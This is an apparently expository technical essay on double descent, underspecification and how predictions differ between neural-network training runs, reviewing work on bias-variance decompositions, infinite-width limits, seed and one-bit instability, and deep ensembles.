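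Double descent does show how much test error depends on which perfect fit training picks. At g = 2, half of the directions in weight space have no effect on predictions on the training data. A perfect fit with the true weights in those directions would have an error of 1, all of it from noise. The perfect fit with the smallest weights has an error of 3, and fits with very large weights in those directions have errors in the millions. All of them have zero training error, so the training data gives no reason to choose one over another. The second descent therefore depends on an inductive bias, in this case the preference for small weights, and would not occur if training picked perfect fits with huge weights instead.

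Belkin and colleagues explain their double descent curves by arguing that a larger model contains more perfect fits, and that the one with the smallest weights usually has smaller weights and is smoother than any perfect fit in a smaller model. As an illustration, they fitted ten points on a line using random features. With 40 features, the weights had a size of about 695, after scaling for the number of features, and the fitted curve was jagged. With 4,000 features, the size was about 159 and the curve looked much smoother. For networks that adjust all their layers, they consider a similar preference for small solutions plausible but not fully understood.

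The held-out errors of these perfect fits run from 1 into the millions. A held-out test would easily distinguish many of them, so they are not yet an example of underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Double descent shows that training data alone can leave an important choice open, which makes it reasonable to ask whether held-out data can too, but it does not answer that question.

### Is the peak an artefact?

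In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that, outside deep learning, the second descent appears only because the experimenters switch to a different way of adding parameters at the threshold. Their simplest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and make one prediction for each leaf. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, neither produced a double descent. By switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

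For trees, this criticism seems right. The switch in linear regression is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest perfect fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step ignores the labels and condenses the p features into n combinations, chosen to capture the variation in the training inputs. The second is ordinary regression on those n combinations. Beyond the threshold, adding features no longer increases the number of coefficients to fit and only improves the combinations. By controlling the two steps separately, they could move the peak away from the threshold or produce several peaks. They also propose a measure of the number of parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. When they plot error against this measure, the curve is the familiar U shape.

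None of this changes the numbers in the table. Error still rises sharply at p = n if one keeps adding features and takes the smallest perfect fit. The dispute is about whether the number of weights is a sensible measure of complexity. Curth and colleagues' analysis even supports the main lesson of the linear model, because the change at the threshold is that more than one perfect fit becomes available.

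Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that Curth and colleagues' measure is implicitly defined through prediction error, so a plot against it could never show a double descent. They instead base their measure on the features a model computes for pairs of inputs. If the features for two inputs are nearly proportional, the model has little freedom to treat the inputs differently and is scored as simple. Plotted against this measure, random-feature models and forests of trees still show a second descent, but neural networks do not. In their experiments, neural networks eventually became less complex by this measure as they grew larger.

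In their network experiments, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but used random starting weights above it. Allerbo and Schön point out that on the handwritten digits the second descent begins exactly at this switch, and they suspect it is an artefact. Belkin and colleagues had also run the experiment with random starting weights at every size, and the double descent was still clearly visible, though the results varied much more. That control may not rule out an artefact, because the step-size schedule also changed at the threshold, and their description of the control doesn't say whether they removed that change too. On small photographs, Allerbo and Schön used one random starting scheme throughout and still found a double descent as the number of hidden units increased.

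The cleanest test is in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), which trained image networks of 13 widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels replaced by random ones. Every width used the same initialization scheme, step-size schedule and number of training steps, and was trained with eight seeds. The test loss still peaked near the interpolation threshold, so the peak in neural networks is real, at least when many of the labels are wrong.

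### Double descent in ordinary practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that practitioners rarely encounter the double descent peak. Ordinary training includes penalties, early stopping and other forms of regularisation, and with enough of these no peak should appear. Studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not find one. Jeffares and van der Schaar both worked on *A U-turn on Double Descent* too, so their argument is not independent of that paper. It does fit the evidence, since the clearest peaks in deep networks come from experiments with deliberately corrupted labels and very long training.

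A missing peak could mean that regularisation has removed it, as in the last column of the table, or that the models are far from the threshold. These are hard to tell apart because the number of weights is a poor guide to where the threshold is. Belkin and colleagues reasoned that a network needs about one weight for every output value it must fit. ImageNet has roughly a million images and a thousand classes, so by this rule fitting it would take about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks have.

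The same rule gives a threshold of 500,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Yet when Cheng and Spiegel made all 50,000 training labels random, the threshold was near width 14, which is only about 76,000 weights by the dimensions they list. Belkin and colleagues trained their networks to match exact output values, whereas Cheng and Spiegel's networks only had to give the labeled class a high probability, which is presumably easier.

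Jeffares and van der Schaar still think double descent is worth studying as a test case for broader theories, and they name underspecification among the topics it has helped researchers reconsider. That seems fair, because when several predictors fit the data, something besides the data must determine which one training produces, whether or not the error curve has a peak.

### What favours the better fits

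The size of a neural network's weights alone doesn't satisfactorily explain which fits are better, since the weights can often change size without changing the network's function. Cheng and Spiegel study what goes wrong at the peak by comparing a trained network with a Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, counting more heavily those that the data and prior assumptions make more plausible.

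Cheng and Spiegel bound the trained network's excess test loss by the sum of four terms. The first depends on how badly the model class matches the truth. The second is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the right weights, and the third is the extra loss from an imperfect prior. The fourth is the loss from using a single trained network instead of the Bayesian average. The bound is linked to data compression because a predictor's loss equals the length of the code it would need to transmit the labels. The second term can only grow as the model class grows, so it cannot produce a second descent, and Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the fourth term does.

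The linear model behaves this way. If the true weights come from a normal distribution, the best ridge fit is the Bayesian average. In the table, the smallest perfect fit is worse than this average by 0.3 at g = 0.5, by 7.6 and 8.7 on either side of the threshold, and by 0.4 at g = 2.

To approximate the average for networks, Cheng and Spiegel added random noise to every training step, so that the weights kept moving among plausible settings, and averaged the predictions from eight such runs. With 20 per cent random labels, this ensemble showed no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, the best possible prediction is a probability of one tenth for each class, which gives a loss of 2.303. At width 14 the ensemble's loss was also 2.303, while ordinary trained networks averaged 8.659. The ordinary networks had memorised their random training labels and made confident wrong predictions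 on new examples, giving the listed label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 on a geometric average.

This is good evidence that relying on one fit is a large part of the problem near the threshold, but it is weaker as an explanation of the whole curve. Cheng and Spiegel did not show that their bound is close to the actual loss, or establish that the wandering networks had reached the right distribution. They also averaged ordinary networks trained from different seeds, which shrank the peak too, although with entirely random labels it remained after averaging 16 networks. As with Garipov and colleagues' averages, the improvement means that the runs returned different predictors, which the linear model could not have shown.

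Wilson argues that error falls again because good fits take up most of the volume of weight space. A solution is flat if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much. Flat solutions occupy a much greater share of that volume in a larger network, so training is more likely to land on one. He measures flatness by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply. In a ResNet-18 and in a linear model, it rises up to the threshold and then falls along with the test error. Wilson also cites work by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss. The resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones, which suggests that volume can partly determine which solution is found, even without gradient descent.

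Flatness depends on how the weights encode the function, a well-known weakness that Wilson acknowledges. In the earlier example of multiplying by a and then by b, the loss is (ab − 1)² for inputs with a mean square of 1. Its steepest curvature is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, though both settings encode the same function.

In the linear model, the loss has the same curvature at every weight setting, so all the perfect fits of a given model are equally flat. Flatness can help compare linear models of different sizes, but it cannot explain why one perfect fit is better than another in the same model, so the explanation has to come from the preference for small weights.

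Compressibility avoids the first problem, because it can apply to the function itself. Wilson uses a classical bound for this. Give every possible predictor h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, with higher probabilities for predictors that have shorter descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every predictor on fresh data is then at most

training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

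This formula depends on how short a description the trained predictor has, not on its number of weights. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error within ten percentage points of the training error requires a predictor that compresses to about 1,400 bits, or about 180 characters of plain text. Even so, Wilson reports that a bound of this family guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. He also cites evidence that larger networks can end up more compressible than smaller ones after training, which would explain the second descent. He says it is an open question why they do.

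The bound applies only to new data from the same distribution, and it is the same for any two predictors with equal training error and descriptions of equal length. It therefore gives no reason to prefer feature 1 to its copy in the two-feature example.

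## Do larger networks differ more from one run to the next?

Theory and experiment mostly suggest that, past the interpolation threshold, where a network has enough weights to fit its training data, making it wider usually makes the predictors from different runs more alike. This is so even though the data determine a larger network's weights less completely, since every extra weight adds a direction in which the weights can move without disturbing the fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, calls a learning problem with more parameters than data points "inherently underspecified", which is correct for weights but comes close to inferring that runs of a larger network should differ more in their predictions too.

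### Separating the seed from the data

In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) treat a trained predictor as the result of three random draws: the training inputs, the noise in their labels, and the network's initial weights. They split the predictor's variance into a part for each draw alone and a part, called an interaction, for each combination of two or three draws. They find the part for the initial weights alone by averaging the prediction over all possible training sets and measuring how much this average varies with the initial weights. An interaction is the variance that its draws explain together beyond what they explain separately.

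An interaction between the initial weights and the training data can account for all of the variance in a prediction, as a toy case shows. Suppose the prediction is the product of two coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, with one flip standing for the initial weights and the other for the training data. The prediction has a variance of 1. Its average over the data flip is zero whichever way the weights flip lands, so the initial weights alone explain none of the variance. The same is true of the data alone, so the interaction explains all of it.

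An experimenter who changes either the seed or the data while fixing the other will see a variance of 1, and may attribute it to whichever changed. Adlam and Pennington found this ambiguity in an earlier method by Neal and colleagues. Depending on the order in which it is applied, the method attributes the variance that grows without limit at the threshold to either optimisation or sampling. Adlam and Pennington prove that only one way of splitting the variance treats all the draws alike and still adds up correctly.

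They calculated each part for a random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the output weights. Belkin and colleagues used the same kind of model on handwritten digits. The "initial weights" here are the hidden layer's weights, which are random and stay fixed. They assumed that the right answer is a linear function of the inputs, and that the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow to infinity in fixed proportions.

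Two parts of the variance become infinite at the interpolation threshold: the interaction between the initial weights and the training inputs, and the three-way interaction that also involves the label noise. The other parts stay finite. The first interaction becomes infinite even when every label is correct, so label noise makes the peak worse but is not needed to produce it.

As in linear regression, the damage comes from a combination of features that barely varies across the training set. Here the features are hidden units, so that combination depends on both the hidden weights and the training examples, and the damage can't be attributed to the random draw of either one alone.

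Above the threshold, and without a penalty on the output weights, Adlam and Pennington's formulas simplify a great deal. Let c be the number of hidden units per training example and s² the variance of the label noise, in units where the right answers have a variance of 1. Let b be the fraction of the signal that the average predictor misses. The variance between runs on the same dataset is then

(b + s²)/(c − 1).

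Neither the rest of the error nor b depends on the number of hidden units. The table gives the values for tanh units, twice as many examples as inputs, and s² = 0.2. With these settings, b is about 0.066.

| Hidden units per example (c) | Error common to all runs | Variance between runs | Error of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.163 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
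| 100 | 0.163 | 0.003 | 0.17 |

In this model, the second descent comes entirely from falling variance between runs. Extra hidden units give the output weights more directions in which to move, but they also make the smallest perfect fit depend less on which random units the network has. The linear regression discussed earlier had a similar peak with no variation between runs, so we have to compare runs to know whether a given peak involves differences between them.

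The decomposition also explains why averaging flattens the peak. Suppose an engineer averages predictors over every combination of k draws of the initial weights and m independent training sets. This divides the variance due to the initial weights alone by k, the variance due to the data alone by m, and the variance due to interactions between the two by km. The peak comes from the interactions, so enough averaging of either kind removes it. Adlam and Pennington confirmed this in simulations. For a given amount of computation, averaging over initial weights was typically more efficient for narrow networks, and averaging over datasets for wide ones.

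Adlam and Pennington call the second method bagging, but they assume a fresh, independent training set each time. Bagging normally means resampling the one dataset the engineer has. Averaging a finite number of networks shrinks the peak but doesn't remove it, which may be why the peak that Cheng and Spiegel found with entirely random labels remained after averaging over 16 networks.

### How much two networks' decision regions overlap

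A random-feature model never trains its hidden layer, so its behaviour might not carry over to ordinary networks. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, tested image classifiers directly. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random and took the flat plane that passes through all three, treating each image as a point in the space of pixel values. Most points on this plane are blends of the three images. They then asked two trained networks to label 2,500 points on the plane and recorded the share on which the networks agreed. The average over 500 such planes is their reproducibility score. (They describe it as "intersection over union", but their formula is simple agreement.)

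Two runs of a standard ResNet-18 disagreed on 16.3 per cent of these blended images. The blends therefore revealed more disagreement than the test set could, because two networks with the reported test accuracy of 95.3 per cent can disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of real test images. This is evidence that runs return different functions, but it is a poor guide to how much they would differ in deployment, because people would not ordinarily submit blended images to a classifier.

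A more accurate model can have a lower reproducibility score. A small vision transformer had a test accuracy of 75.5 per cent and a reproducibility score of 75.1 per cent, while an MLP-Mixer, another alternative to convolutional networks, had an accuracy of 82.0 per cent and a reproducibility score of 66.5 per cent. The optimiser also affected reproducibility. ResNet-18 scored 79.8 per cent with Adam and 87.2 per cent with a method that favours flat minima, although the difference in accuracy was less than three percentage points.

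Among the convolutional networks Somepalli and colleagues compared, the wider ones tended to be more reproducible, and the widest, a WideResNet with 30 times the usual number of channels, scored highest. To see what happens near the threshold, they trained versions of ResNet-18 with widths from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size, for 4,000 passes through the data. In one set of runs, they replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones. Test error in those runs reached a low point at width 4, peaked at width 10 and then fell. Reproducibility was high for very narrow and very wide networks but dropped sharply around the peak.

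In the pictures of the planes, the networks of width 10 had broken the plane into many small regions with different labels, and these fragments changed from run to run. At width 64 the regions were large and smooth again, even though the networks still fitted almost all the wrong labels. This suggests that the peak in test error came from extra fragments that the networks did not need in order to fit the data. The patches of wrong answers that a network must create around mislabelled images explain the peak less well, because Somepalli and colleagues found that these patches grew as the networks widened, while test error fell. The explanation based on extra fragments also agrees with the random-feature model, where the second descent is entirely a fall in variation between runs.

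With correct labels, test error had no peak, but reproducibility still dipped slightly near the threshold. Runs can therefore differ more at some network sizes than at others even when test error has no peak.

The results do not match the theory perfectly. With wrong labels, the peak came before the networks fit all the mislabelled images, whereas in simple linear models it comes when training error reaches zero. Somepalli and colleagues found a similar dip when they fixed the initial weights and varied the data, as one would expect if the cause were an interaction. However, in the main text they describe this experiment as randomising the data sampling, but in the appendix they describe it as changing the order of the data. If they changed only the order, they varied another part of the seed and did not test the effect of a new dataset.

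They also describe wide architectures as producing "nearly identical" models, which seems too strong for a standard ResNet-18 whose runs disagree on one point in six. Their evidence shows that reproducibility rises with width beyond the threshold, but not that disagreement approaches zero.

### The limit of infinite width

Whether the difference between runs reaches zero depends on how training starts. In the random-feature model, the hidden weights affect predictions only through a kernel, which measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs. The kernel is an average over hidden units, so for a fixed dataset it converges to a fixed value as units are added, by the law of large numbers, and every seed then gives the same predictor.

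Ordinary networks differ from this model in two ways: they train all their layers, and their outputs before training are usually random rather than zero. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training, which makes the output nearly linear in the changes to the weights. With squared error and sufficiently small steps, the trained network's prediction at an input x is approximately

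initial output at x + q(x) · (training labels − initial outputs on the training inputs).

Here q(x) is a list with one number per training example, which measures how strongly a correction at that example carries over to x. A kernel determines these numbers.

Both the kernel and the initial function vary with the seed. As the network widens, the kernel varies less between seeds, and the variance it causes shrinks in proportion to one over the width. The initial function still varies even in an infinitely wide network, where the untrained output at a given input follows a bell curve with a fixed spread. Training cancels the initial function exactly at the training inputs, but only partly elsewhere.

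Suppose a network is trained on one example. Its initial outputs at x and at the training input each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, and correcting the output at the training input changes the output at x by r times as much. The variance of the trained prediction at x is then 1 − r². For an input that closely resembles the training example, with r = 0.9, it is 0.19. For an unfamiliar input, with r = 0.1, it is 0.99, so training has removed almost none of the initial randomness. The width does not appear in the formula. The remaining randomness corresponds to the difference d in the two-feature model, which gradient descent never changed.

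Random initial outputs leave some variation between runs at any width. Engineers can remove it by subtracting the initial function from the network's output before training, so that every run starts from an output of zero. Variation between runs then vanishes as the width grows, provided that the dataset stays the same size, the network stays in the nearly linear regime and training continues until the fit is complete. If the dataset instead grows in proportion to the width, variation remains even when every run starts from zero, because the number of hidden units per example in the formula above stays the same.

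Kobayashi and colleagues tested the predicted shrinkage with ensembles of 100 networks, each trained on 100 images of digits or small photographs. The variance due to the kernel fell in proportion to one over the width at every depth they tried, although it still contributed noticeably in fairly wide networks. Their proof is narrower than their experiments, covering only networks with one hidden layer. For full training, it also assumes that the kernel changes very little, which experiments support but nobody had proved.

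Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10, though they do not claim that their theory applies there. Removing the initial function still changed how well the ensemble's disagreement separated CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images, even after the training loss had fallen to virtually zero. Traces of the initial function therefore seem to survive ordinary training. The evidence that removing them helps is weaker, because the researchers highlighted improvements at a significance level of 0.2, far looser than the usual 0.05.

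Disagreement among an ensemble's members can signal that an input is unfamiliar, so more agreement between runs is not always an advantage. *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* (Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe, 2021) reports that far beyond the interpolation threshold, enlarging the members made ensembles worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It also made their confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy and raised their test loss. Training the members for longer had a similar effect.

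Greater agreement between larger members could explain the poorer detection, but probably not the rise in test loss. In the random-feature model, an average over very many runs has the same error at every width beyond the threshold (0.163 in the table), so larger members should not make the ensemble worse. In real networks they do, which suggests that width also changes what the members have in common. A model with untrained hidden weights may well not capture that change.

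### A shift aimed at one run

Even if runs become more alike with width, they can still differ considerably in the wide-network limit that D'Amour and colleagues use to show the dangers of underspecification. Their analysis also uses a random-feature model in which the correct function is linear and the output weights are the smallest that fit the data. But the number of examples and the number of inputs grow along with the number of hidden units, as in Adlam and Pennington's analysis, so an "infinitely wide" network may have only two hidden units per example.

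In this limit, any two draws of the hidden weights give predictors with the same held-out error. To compare the predictors themselves, D'Amour and colleagues divide the mean squared difference between two runs' predictions by the error of one run. The ratio is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if their errors are uncorrelated. They find it is close to 2 over a wide range of sizes.

Their appendix shows that the errors of different runs are orthogonal. Their main text describes this result as the prediction functions being nearly as orthogonal as they can be, which is a much more dramatic claim. In the tanh example above, but with noise-free labels, two runs with two hidden units per training example have a ratio of 1.8, yet their predictions have a correlation of about 0.93. The runs agree on most of the signal but make different mistakes. The ratio falls with width in this example,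 to about 1 at ten hidden units per training example and 0.16 at a hundred.

D'Amour and colleagues then construct a change in the inputs that harms one predictor and spares another. A trained predictor responds to a small constant shift in the inputs almost as if it were linear, with some coefficients a. The right answer is exactly linear, with coefficients β. The part of a perpendicular to β, called e, is pure error because it makes the predictor respond to changes that don't affect the right answer.

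If we add the same vector, of length Δ and pointing along e, to every test input, the right answers stay the same, but the predictor's outputs all move and its mean squared error rises by Δ²|e|². The error of a second predictor, with its own spurious part e′, rises by Δ²|e′|² times the squared cosine of the angle between e and e′, so it barely rises if the two spurious parts are nearly at right angles.

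In calculations with 80 inputs, the error of the targeted predictor rose about threefold, while the error of a predictor with independently drawn hidden weights hardly rose. Averages over 50 simulations agreed with the formulas. This proves that predictors that differ only in their random draw can have equal held-out error and still behave very differently after a shift. All three claims hold in this one model: many weight settings fit the data, different runs return different functions, and those functions give different predictions on new inputs.

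It does not show that such shifts are common. The threefold increase depends on the chosen length of the shift. The extra error grows with Δ², so a shift twice as long would multiply the error by about nine, as long as the shift remained small compared with the inputs. The direction matters even more. A shift of the same length in a random direction would, on average, add only about one eightieth of the extra error due to e, so the error would rise by a few per cent instead of tripling. D'Amour and colleagues choose the direction by looking inside the predictor they want to harm, as an attacker might. A hospital that buys a new camera also shifts its inputs, but not in a direction chosen to exploit the mistakes of a predictor trained from one seed.

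The second predictor is not safer in general, because it has its own harmful direction. Choosing another seed moves the weakness without removing it. Averaging many runs would cancel most of the spurious part that varies with the seed, but not the part that comes from the shared training data.

Making networks much wider has the same effect as averaging. With enough hidden units per example, every run approaches the same predictor, and e and e′ become the same vector. A shift along that vector then harms all the runs equally. This removes the deployment instability, but every run still responds to something it should ignore, as did the two-feature runs that all started from zero.

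## What do networks trained from different seeds disagree about?

The simplest way to use the differences between runs is to train several networks and average their predictions. Engineers had long done this to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to find out how uncertain a prediction is. Their procedure has five steps:

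1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and train it with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network states the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is one. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome (1 for the right class and 0 for the others).
2. Make several copies of the network, five by default, each with its own random starting weights.
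3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Optionally, also train each copy on altered inputs. For a photograph, this means shifting every pixel by 1 per cent of its range in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. Average the copies' probabilities.

If the task is to predict a number, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Two members that predict 8 and 12, each with a variance of 1, therefore give a combined variance of 5.

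Ensembles of decision trees often use bagging, which resamples the data for each member. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and random starting weights and data order already produced enough variety. A standard deep ensemble is therefore a set of runs of one pipeline that differ only in the seed, so disagreements among its members show which predictions the pipeline does not determine.

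### Why averaging reduces error

For squared error, a little algebra shows exactly how much averaging helps. Let f₁ to f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f̄ their mean and y the right answer. Each member's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of fᵢ − f̄, which is zero, so what remains is

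(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the mean prediction. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean prediction is 11, with a squared error of 1, and each member is 3 away from it, so the spread is 9. Adding a third member that predicts 11 lowers the average error to 7 and the spread to 6, so the ensemble's error is still 1.

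The gain from averaging two networks' predictions depends only on how far apart the predictions are, not on why they differ or what the right answer is. If the networks predict 8 and 14, the squared error of their average is exactly 9 lower than the average of their squared errors, even if the right answer is 100 and both predictions are far off.

The identity also compares the ensemble with its average member, which may be much worse than its best member. If two members predict 12 and 16 when the right answer is 10, the ensemble predicts 14 and has a squared error of 16, while the first member alone has a squared error of 4.

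In the two-feature model with starting weights of standard deviation 0.1, averaging very many runs lowered the deployment error only from 0.255 to 0.25. The spread is therefore 0.005, and the runs share nearly all of the error.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same identity to the Brier score, though its printed equation has the sign reversed. An ensemble is never worse than its average member on the Brier score or cross-entropy. Accuracy has no such guarantee, so gains in accuracy are an empirical finding. For example, if three members give the right one of two classes probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average is about 0.37 and the ensemble is wrong.

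### Separate runs and samples around one run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked in *Deep Ensembles* whether networks from separate training runs differ more from each other than networks made by perturbing a single run. They used three image networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent, and ran larger tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The weights of two separate runs had a cosine similarity close to zero, but this is weak evidence that the functions differ. Two long lists of random numbers nearly always have a cosine similarity close to zero, and so, probably, would a trained network's weights before and after its units are reordered, which doesn't change its predictions.

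Fort and colleagues' better measure is the disagreement rate, the share of test images on which two networks predict different labels. Less accurate networks can disagree on more images, so they divided this rate by the error rate of the network being compared with a reference run. They also calculated the rate expected if the two networks made mistakes independently and chose wrong labels at random. With ten classes and 90 per cent accuracy, exactly one network would be right on 18 per cent of images. Both would be wrong on 1 per cent, and they would choose different wrong labels in eight ninths of those cases. They would therefore disagree on 18.9 per cent of images, or 1.89 times the error rate. Real runs disagreed less than this, so their mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

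For comparison, they generated networks around a single trained solution in four ways:

- They moved the weights in a random direction.
- They switched off random parts of the network, a technique known as dropout.
- They drew each weight from a bell curve fitted to its recent values during training.
- They drew all the weights together from a distribution that also reflected how those values had varied jointly.

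The more these samples' predictions differed from the original ones, the more accuracy they lost. Separate runs disagreed more while keeping their full accuracy, which, by the identity, makes for a better ensemble. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. It also appeared on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A measure of how far five networks' probabilities diverge was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for independent bell curves.

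A single run can produce more varied networks than these four methods do. Garipov and colleagues repeatedly changed the step size during a run and got networks that disagreed about three quarters as often as networks from separate runs. Fort and colleagues tested a related method, which did well in absolute terms but still produced significantly less variety than separate runs.

Fort and colleagues conclude that different seeds explore different "modes", by which in practice they seem to mean clusters of similar functions. The word usually means a peak of a probability distribution, which here would be a low point of the loss. A footnote instead defines a mode as a unique function, because different weights can encode the same one. By that definition, two networks that differ on a single possible input are two modes, but the paper also describes the varied samples around one solution as belonging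 to a single mode. The experiments show that such clusters exist and that separate runs usually land in different ones. They did not test whether each cluster relies on different image features.

### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested whether a new seed, which changes every starting weight, matters far more than a tiny disturbance. They used a 14-layer ResNet that reached 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each.

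Changing only the starting weights produced a disagreement rate of 10.7 per cent, and changing only the order of the data produced 10.6 per cent. Changing only the random alterations to the images produced 10.7 per cent. With all of these fixed, rounding differences in the graphics processor's software still produced 10.5 per cent, so recording the seed is not always enough to reproduce a predictor. Fort and colleagues also found that networks trained on graphics processors from the same starting weights and data could make different predictions, but in their experiments the starting weights mattered more than the data order. The two results may differ because the effect of data order depends on the step size, as Fort and colleagues also observed.

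Summers and Dinneen then held everything else fixed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points. The difference was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90 per cent accuracy. Across 100 runs that differed only by such a change, the disagreement rate was 10.6 per cent, almost the same as with new seeds.

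The table compares these one-bit changes with runs in which every source of randomness varied. The last two columns give the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from averaging two networks.

| Network and data | Disagreement, all sources (%) | Disagreement, one bit (%) | Gain, all sources | Gain, one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
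| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7 | 20.6 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.011 |

A small language model behaved like the image networks, with disagreement rates of 17.4 per cent when all sources of randomness varied and 17.7 per cent when only one bit changed. On handwritten digits, the one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as all sources together, and a much smaller gain from ensembling. In models without hidden layers, whose training loss has no separate valleys, changing one bit altered no test predictions. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

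Training amplifies almost any difference between runs until they are about as far apart as the pipeline allows. This explains why the sources of variation have such similar effects, and why their effects do not add up when they act together. The differences can also arise after training has begun. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, accuracy varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. Frankle and colleagues likewise found that copies of a network that separated late generally disagreed about as much as copies that separated early.

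The two ResNet-14 runs disagree on 10.7 per cent of the images, about as often as either is wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, may explain why the two rates are similar. With 10 per cent error each, both networks must be wrong on at least 4.6 per cent of the images. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 1 per cent and would disagree on 18.9 per cent.

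Averaging more networks makes the result more stable, but only gradually. Two ensembles of five networks still disagreed on 4.1 per cent of the images, and two ensembles of twenty disagreed on 2.0 per cent. An ensemble is therefore still one of many predictors that the procedure could have returned.

### Members as hypotheses

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, connect ensembles directly to underdetermination. They describe neural networks as "typically underspecified by the data" and able to represent many compelling but different solutions. A Bayesian predictor averages over all of these instead of choosing one. Each weight setting counts in proportion to its posterior, which combines its prior plausibility with how well it fits the data:

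p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

Nobody can calculate this integral for a large network. A deep ensemble replaces it with an average over a few trained networks, as though each were a sample from the posterior. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that ensembles can be seen as an approximation to Bayesian methods, though people have mistaken them for a rival approach.

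This reading is exactly right in the two-feature model. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The data fix the sum of the weights but not their difference d, so d keeps its prior distribution. Gradient descent doesn't change d either, so if the engineers draw the starting weights from the prior, the trained models are exact samples from the posterior. Their average still relies on the copy for half of its output, so correct Bayesian averaging does not protect against a choice that the data leave open.

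That argument needs noiseless labels and a model that is linear in its weights. For ordinary networks, there is no general reason to expect training to reach each function as often as the posterior requires. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (July 2026) say that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods, but they mention later work that links the two more rigorously. They also mention a variant that comes closer to the posterior by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

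Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines its members permanently. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but the only two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.9. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bayesian averaging puts almost all its weight on 0.2, which fits the results better. The plain average of the two is 0.55, which is much closer to the truth. So when no member is right, an ensemble can do well for reasons that have little to do with approximating a posterior.

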